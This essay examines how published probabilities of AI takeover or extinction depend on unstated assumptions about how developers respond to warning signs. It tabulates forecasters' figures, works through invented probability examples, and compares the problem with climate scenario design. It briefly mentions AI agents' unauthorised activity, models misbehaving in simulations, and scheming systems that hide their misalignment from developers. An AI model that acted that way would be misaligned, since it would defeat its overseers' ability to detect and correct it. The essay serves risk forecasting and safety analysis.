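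These gaps probably make companies look more responsive than they are. A company has much more reason to publicise a warning it acted on than one it ignored. Suppose companies act on half of all warnings, and the public hears about 90% of those but only 30% of the ones they ignore. Then 45% of all warnings would be publicly known and acted on, and 15% would be publicly known and ignored, so companies would appear to act on three-quarters of warnings instead of half. These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

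However, publicity can't be the only reason companies act, because Anthropic's rollback and its freeze on training environments came before anyone outside was pressing it about them. OpenAI's wider review has also led it to inform more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times, which a company that wanted to bury its warnings would be unlikely to do.

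Stopping also hurt a developer's business less than usual in 2026. Four leading developers had similar incidents within a few months, so a company that paused could expect its rivals to have problems of their own. Investors didn't seem to mind either. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning its six-week delay made the news, although according to techtrenches.dev, index funds had to buy the stock that day for an unrelated reason.

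Delays will probably set developers back more in the future. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and the same delay would matter more if the gap were smaller. Once AI systems do most of the research, a developer that stops using them for a week will also give up more progress than it would now. In the fictional scenario *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, the company loses perhaps $2 billion of its value a day during a pause and chooses the cheapest repairs it can find so that it can start again. A real company that has just sold shares to the public would have the same incentive.

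For Carlsmith's correction step, the events of 2026 are evidence that companies will heed a visible warning when doing so means a delay of a few weeks. They are much weaker evidence that heeding it works, since OpenAI needed a second pause soon after the first and Anthropic's newer models still misbehaved in simulations. They also don't show what a company would do if the only adequate response were to stop for years. Amodei still considers halting AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", as KTVU quotes him, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

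## Comparing and converting figures with different baselines

Almost no two published figures rest on the same assumptions about what developers do. The table below lists the main figures with each author's answers to the four questions. "Averaged" means that the author allowed for several possibilities and combined them.

| Author and date | Figure | Outcome | Techniques | Diligence | Response to warning signs | Competition |
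|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah, 2019 | About 10% | Extinction caused by AI acting against people | New ones allowed, but not from current longtermists | Ordinary researchers work on safety | Find the cause and fix it | Weak, since caution is in everyone's interest |
| Christiano, 2019 | 10%, or 5% with a concerted effort by longtermists | Expected value of the future lost | Not stated | With or without that effort | Researchers try to fix the problem | Not stated |
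| Carlsmith, 2021 | About 5%, raised in 2022 to over 10% | Existential catastrophe by 2070 | Averaged | Averaged | Averaged | Averaged |
| Cotra, 2022 | Over 50% | Takeover | Those of 2022 | Basic and obvious steps only | Penalise the behaviour and carry on | Strong, and nobody pauses |
| Karnofsky, 2023 | Under 90% | Takeover | No very surprising insights | Little concern about takeover | Not stated | Not stated |
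| Carlsmith, 2023 | About 25% | Scheming | Baseline methods, without strong interpretability tools | Not stated | Not stated | Broadly as in 2023 |
| Bentham's Bulldog, 2025 | 2.6% | Catastrophe | Averaged | Averaged | 60% chance of a successful shutdown after a near miss | Not stated |
| Greenblatt, 2025, Plan A | 7% | Takeover | About ten more years of research | Heavy investment in safety | Not stated | Limited by international agreement |
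| Greenblatt, 2025, Plan E | 75% | Takeover | Not stated | Very little safety work | Not stated | Not stated |
| Dalrymple, January 2026 | 5–8% | Extinction | Today's only (Transformer's paraphrase), or self-improving AI (his own account) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Dickens, March 2026 | At least 25% | Extinction | Not stated | About as careless as now | Not stated | Companies keep racing |
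| Kokotajlo, 2026 | Over 50% | Loss of control | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Current race conditions |

The figures from Hubinger, Hinton and Amodei that Axios collected would add three rows with "not stated" in all of the last four columns.

Only Cotra and Shah settle on an answer to every question. Seven of the twelve rows have no answer about warning signs. This is a serious gap, because removing the correction step from Carlsmith's 2021 argument could more than double his total.

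No two rows match in every column. Cotra's figure and Greenblatt's for Plan E are perhaps the closest pair, because both are about takeover and both assume that companies do little to prevent it. Cotra's "over 50%" is also compatible with Greenblatt's 75%. But the company in Cotra's scenario works hard on its models' everyday behaviour, and Greenblatt doesn't say whether the companies in Plan E do.

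A fair comparison requires matching the outcomes as well as the baselines. Greenblatt has guessed that human extinction would follow in about a quarter of takeovers. If that share is the same under every plan, his 75% chance of takeover under Plan E implies about a 19% chance of extinction. That is lower than Dickens's minimum of 25%, although Plan E sounds at least as careless as the trajectory Dickens describes. Someone who compared the two published numbers directly would wrongly conclude that Greenblatt was the more pessimistic of the two.

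Different deadlines cause the same problem to a lesser extent. Carlsmith's 2021 estimate runs to 2070, Hubinger's covers only the next decade, and most of the others have no end date.

### One set of beliefs, three figures

Suppose that companies build AI capable of taking over, and that a forecaster wants the probability that it does so by 2050. All the numbers in this example are invented. The forecaster puts the risk at 60% if developers ignore warning signs and 10% if they heed them, and thinks there is a 70% chance that they will heed them. The overall risk is

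0.70 × 10% + 0.30 × 60% = 7% + 18% = 25%

Suppose three people hold these beliefs. One wants to show what is at stake and publishes 60%, "if nobody acts on the warnings". Another, asked for a forecast, gives 25%. The third works at a company that intends to act on warnings, and publishes 10%. A newspaper that dropped the qualifying phrases could report a sixfold disagreement, even though all three hold the same beliefs.

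Averaging wouldn't help. The mean of the three figures is about 32%, and none of the three believes that the overall risk is 32%.

When conditional risk estimates are combined in a weighted average, they must come from the same person, or at least from people who agree about how AI works. Suppose we take Cotra's 50% as the risk when developers respond badly and Shah's 10% as the risk when they respond well. With a 70% chance of a good response, the weighted average is 22%. This result isn't valid because Cotra and Shah have different views of the technology, and one figure is for takeover while the other is for extinction. Cotra might put the risk with responsive developers well above 10%, and Shah might put the risk with careless ones well below 50%.

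### Two mistakes in chains of probabilities

Forecasters often multiply several probabilities together, as Carlsmith did in 2021, and conditional figures can go wrong there in two ways.

One mistake is to use the 60% as if it were the overall risk. Suppose someone sees a 50% chance that companies build AI capable of takeover in time, and multiplies this by 60% to get 30%. That result is right only if developers ignore every warning, an assumption the calculation leaves unstated. Multiplying by the 25% instead gives the correct figure, 12.5%.

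The opposite mistake is to discount twice for the chance that developers heed the warnings. A reader might multiply the 25% by the 30% chance that developers ignore the warnings, and get 7.5%. But the forecaster had already allowed for developers heeding the warnings when working out the 25%. The probability that developers ignore the warnings and AI then takes over is 0.30 × 60%, or 18%.

The 7.5% can't be the overall risk, because the overall risk is an average and must be at least as high as the lowest number that goes into it. The risk is 10% even when developers are certain to heed the warnings.

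The double discount is an easy mistake to make with real estimates. Someone impressed by the pauses of 2026 might halve Carlsmith's 5% because companies turned out to be responsive. But that figure already includes a good chance of correction, so only responsiveness beyond what it assumed should lower it. In the invented example, a forecaster who learned that companies were more responsive than expected might raise the chance of heeding warnings from 70% to 80%. The overall risk would then fall from 25% to 20%. Multiplying the original 25% by the new 20% chance of ignored warnings would wrongly give 5%.

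### When misalignment hides the warnings

So far the example treats the chance that developers heed a warning as independent of how dangerous the systems are. The two may be linked, as with Greenblatt's plans, because developers can only heed warning signs they notice, and systems that hide their aims give them fewer signs to notice.

We can include this by splitting the example into two equally likely cases. In one, any misalignment tends to show. In the other, it tends to stay hidden and the systems are more dangerous. The term "ignored" then also has to cover warnings that nobody saw.

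| | Misalignment tends to show | Misalignment tends to hide |
|---|---|---|
| Risk if warnings are ignored | 40% | 80% |
| Risk if warnings are heeded | 5% | 15% |
| Chance that developers heed them | 90% | 50% |
| Resulting risk | 8.5% | 47.5% |

The first three rows average 60%, 10% and 70%, as in the original example. The overall risk is the average of 8.5% and 47.5%, which is 28%, three points more than before. It rises because developers now fail to respond most often in the case where failing to respond is most dangerous. If the two cases were equally dangerous, the overall risk would still be 25%, however unevenly the warnings were distributed between them.

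If the more dangerous systems were instead the more visible ones, and developers heeded warnings 90% of the time for those systems and 50% of the time for the others, the overall risk would be 22%. It isn't obvious which effect is larger for present systems.

Because of this dependence, "the risk if developers ignore warnings" can refer to two different figures. The risk is 60% if we stipulate that developers ignore warnings in both cases. But hidden misalignment is overrepresented among the worlds where developers actually ignore warnings. It accounts for five-sixths of those worlds here, so the risk in them is about 73%. In the worlds where developers heed warnings, the risk is about 9%. Calculating the overall risk requires the 73% and the 9%. Someone deciding whether to spend money on making developers more responsive would want the 60% and the 10%.

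With these numbers, the dependence can raise the overall risk to at most 29.5%, and only if developers heed every warning in the less dangerous case. So it matters far less than knowing whether a published figure is the 60%, the 25% or the 10%.

It has a larger effect on what to do. The 70% chance of heeding could describe companies that act on every sign they see, if signs appear 90% of the time in one case and 50% of the time in the other. Making such companies more conscientious would not reduce the risk, but better detection might reduce it a lot. If better detection raised the chance that developers notice and heed signs of hidden misalignment from 50% to 80%, the overall risk would fall from 28% to about 18%.

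### When a figure changes what developers do

Developers read these estimates, and some publish their own. An alarming figure might make them more careful, which would lower the risk and leave the figure too high. A reassuring one might have the opposite effect.

Let *q* be the overall risk that a respected forecaster publishes, and suppose that the chance *h* of developers heeding warnings rises with it:

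*h* = 0.50 + 0.80*q*

In the simple version of the example, the actual risk is 0.10*h* + 0.60(1 − *h*), or 0.60 − 0.50*h*, where *h* is the chance that developers heed warnings. If the forecaster publishes 50%, developers heed warnings 90% of the time and the risk falls to 15%. If the forecaster publishes 5%, they heed warnings only 54% of the time and the risk is 33%. Only 25% stays accurate after publication, because developers then heed warnings 70% of the time, which makes the risk 25%.

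The equation for *h* is made up, and no one knows how strongly real developers react to published numbers. A single forum post probably has very little effect, but a figure from the head of an AI company, or from someone governments consult, could have more. In 2026 many people could also react to the incidents themselves, which makes the effect of any published number hard to detect.

Conditional estimates mostly avoid this problem. The 60% remains correct even if publishing it makes everybody careful, because it applies only if they aren't. This is a good reason to publish the conditional figures alongside the overall one. If a forecaster publishes only the overall figure and the warning works, the forecast will look wrong years later.

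### What can be converted

How far a reader can convert a figure depends on which probabilities the author provides. In the simple example, suppose the author reveals one number at a time. The middle column relies on the assumption that heeding a warning never makes things worse.

| What the author has given | Overall risk, if heeding never raises the risk | Overall risk without that assumption |
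|---|---|---|
| 60% if warnings are ignored | 0–60% | 0–100% |
| The same, and a 70% chance that developers heed them | 18–60% | 18–88% |
| The same, and 10% if warnings are heeded | 25% | 25% |

The estimate is 18% if heeding the warnings removes all the risk, and 88% if heeding them makes takeover certain. The second case is extreme, but heeding a warning could do some harm, for example if it only teaches the model to be patient, as Cotra fears.

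A reader can also work backwards from an overall figure. If the overall risk of takeover is 25% and there is a 30% chance that developers ignore the warnings, then the risk when they ignore them is at most 25% / 0.30, or about 83%. It is also at least 25%, assuming that heeding the warnings never raises the risk. That range is wide, but it rules out a claim that takeover is 95% likely when developers ignore the warnings.

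Among the real estimates, the one from Bentham's Bulldog is easy to convert because he gives a probability for every step, so a reader who doubts the shutdown can change that probability. Carlsmith's 2021 argument gives only bounds. Readers who supply a probability for Cotra's three assumptions can use her figure to calculate a minimum for the overall risk.

Readers can also fully convert Greenblatt's figures between levels of effort, because his post on the five plans gives both the probability of each plan and the risk of takeover under it. A reader who expects more political will than he does can change the probabilities and calculate a new total. His separate overall figure of 35% is a useful check on the total from his own probabilities.

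Hubinger, Hinton and Amodei don't state a baseline, so nobody can convert their figures. Turning Carlsmith's 25% for scheming into a risk of takeover requires knowing how often scheming models succeed and how often models that aren't scheming take over anyway. Guessing the missing numbers is fine as long as readers remember that the result is partly their own estimate, not just Carlsmith's.

### How climate researchers dealt with the same problem

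Climate researchers argued for years over RCP 8.5, a pathway with very high greenhouse gas emissions. Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *Emissions*, objected to calling it "business as usual" and asked people to stop treating the worst case as the most likely outcome. Hausfather later told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) it was "a reasonable criticism" that people had too often read the pathway this way, which was never its purpose. He and two colleagues also wrote that scenarios like RCP 8.5 were not the most likely outcome even if the world did nothing.

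People debating AI can easily miss that bad conduct and the worst case are different assumptions. In the example with hidden misalignment, 60% is the risk if developers ignore warnings, and 80% is the risk if they ignore warnings and the systems also turn out to be the dangerous kind. An author who has the 80% in mind but describes it as what happens "if developers don't act" has left out the assumption that the systems are dangerous.

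Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy disagreed with Hausfather and Peters. In *'Worst-case' CO2 emissions scenario is best for assessing climate risk and impacts* (2020), they argued that RCP 8.5 was the most appropriate pathway for assessing the impacts of climate change up to 2050. Since their claim stops at 2050, it could be true even if the pathway is a poor guide to 2100. Likewise, the assumption that AI companies will keep behaving as they do now is safer for the next two years than for the next twenty.

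Climate scientist Gavin Schmidt wrote on RealClimate (2020) that he was happy for researchers to drop the label "business as usual", but that this alone was "not very substantive". He has a point, because renaming a scenario doesn't change the simulations. Replacing "by default" with a more careful phrase would achieve equally little if the author still didn't say what developers do.

*The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) sets out the next generation of climate scenarios, seven in all, for modelling groups around the world to run. Each has a plain name and a stated assumption. In High, governments roll back their current climate policies. In Medium, policies stay as they were in 2025. In High-to-Low, emissions roughly follow the High path until the second half of the century, and then strong measures bring net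 carbon dioxide emissions to zero by 2100. In an AI equivalent of High-to-Low, developers would ignore the early warnings and respond to a later one. None of the estimates in the table describes this case separately.

Hausfather explains in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (2026) that the Medium scenario includes policies governments have officially implemented, but not pledges without legislation behind them. Forecasters of AI risk could use the same rule. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for research would then count as current practice once the company was doing it, but a promise to pause at some future threshold would not.

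Van Vuuren and colleagues give no probabilities for the seven scenarios because, they say, that would take subjective judgements that researchers don't widely share. They warn against reading Medium as the most likely scenario, though they do expect High to be less likely than those in the middle of the range, because they designed it to be as high as plausible. A reader therefore can't get an overall forecast of warming from the scenarios alone, just as nobody can get an overall risk of takeover from Cotra's argument alone.

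They also acknowledge that all seven scenarios assume climate change itself has no impacts along the way. This matters most in High, where the impacts would be largest. An AI estimate that ignores how people would react to a trillion dollars of damage has a similar gap, which is also largest in the worst scenarios.

Stating a projection's assumptions helps explain why it changed. Current policies now point to roughly 1.7°C less warming by 2100 than the old worst case did. Hausfather attributes about 0.7°C of the difference to progress in cutting emissions. The remaining 1°C or so is there because the old baseline was never particularly likely. AI estimates also need to separate changes in the outlook from changes in the baseline. In the invented example, the drop from 60% if warnings are ignored to 25% overall comes entirely from changing the baseline, so a forecaster who published the first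 figure one year and the second the next would wrongly appear to have become much more hopeful.

Hausfather could compare the old and new scenarios because he ran both through the same simple climate model. Forecasters of AI risk have no such model, so their figures are judgements, but they could still all use the same scenarios. If each forecaster estimated the risk under the same set of descriptions of developers' conduct, differences between forecasters on one description would mostly reflect their views of the technology, and differences between one forecaster's estimates would show how much that forecaster thinks conduct matters. Greenblatt's five plans are a reasonable first draft of such a set, although they would need a separate entry for what developers do after a warning.

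### The minimum an estimate should state

An estimate of misalignment risk doesn't need a long report behind it to be usable. It does need these:

- the event, and the date by which it would happen
- the date of the estimate
- whether the figure is conditional or overall
- an answer to each of the four questions about developers, even if the answer is "averaged" or "no view"
- for a conditional figure, how likely the author thinks its baseline is
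- for an overall figure, the risk if developers heed warnings, the risk if they don't, and the chance that they will

The last item is the one that authors most often leave out, and it is also the most useful, since it lets readers who expect better or worse conduct put in their own number. The forecaster in the invented example could cover the whole list in a short paragraph:

"As of December 2026, if companies build AI capable of taking over, I think there is a 25% chance that it does so by 2050. That is the weighted average of my estimates of 10% if developers act on warning signs, which I think is 70% likely, and 60% if they miss or ignore them. I'm assuming that alignment techniques and safety teams keep growing as they have since 2023, and that no company gets more than six months ahead of its rivals."
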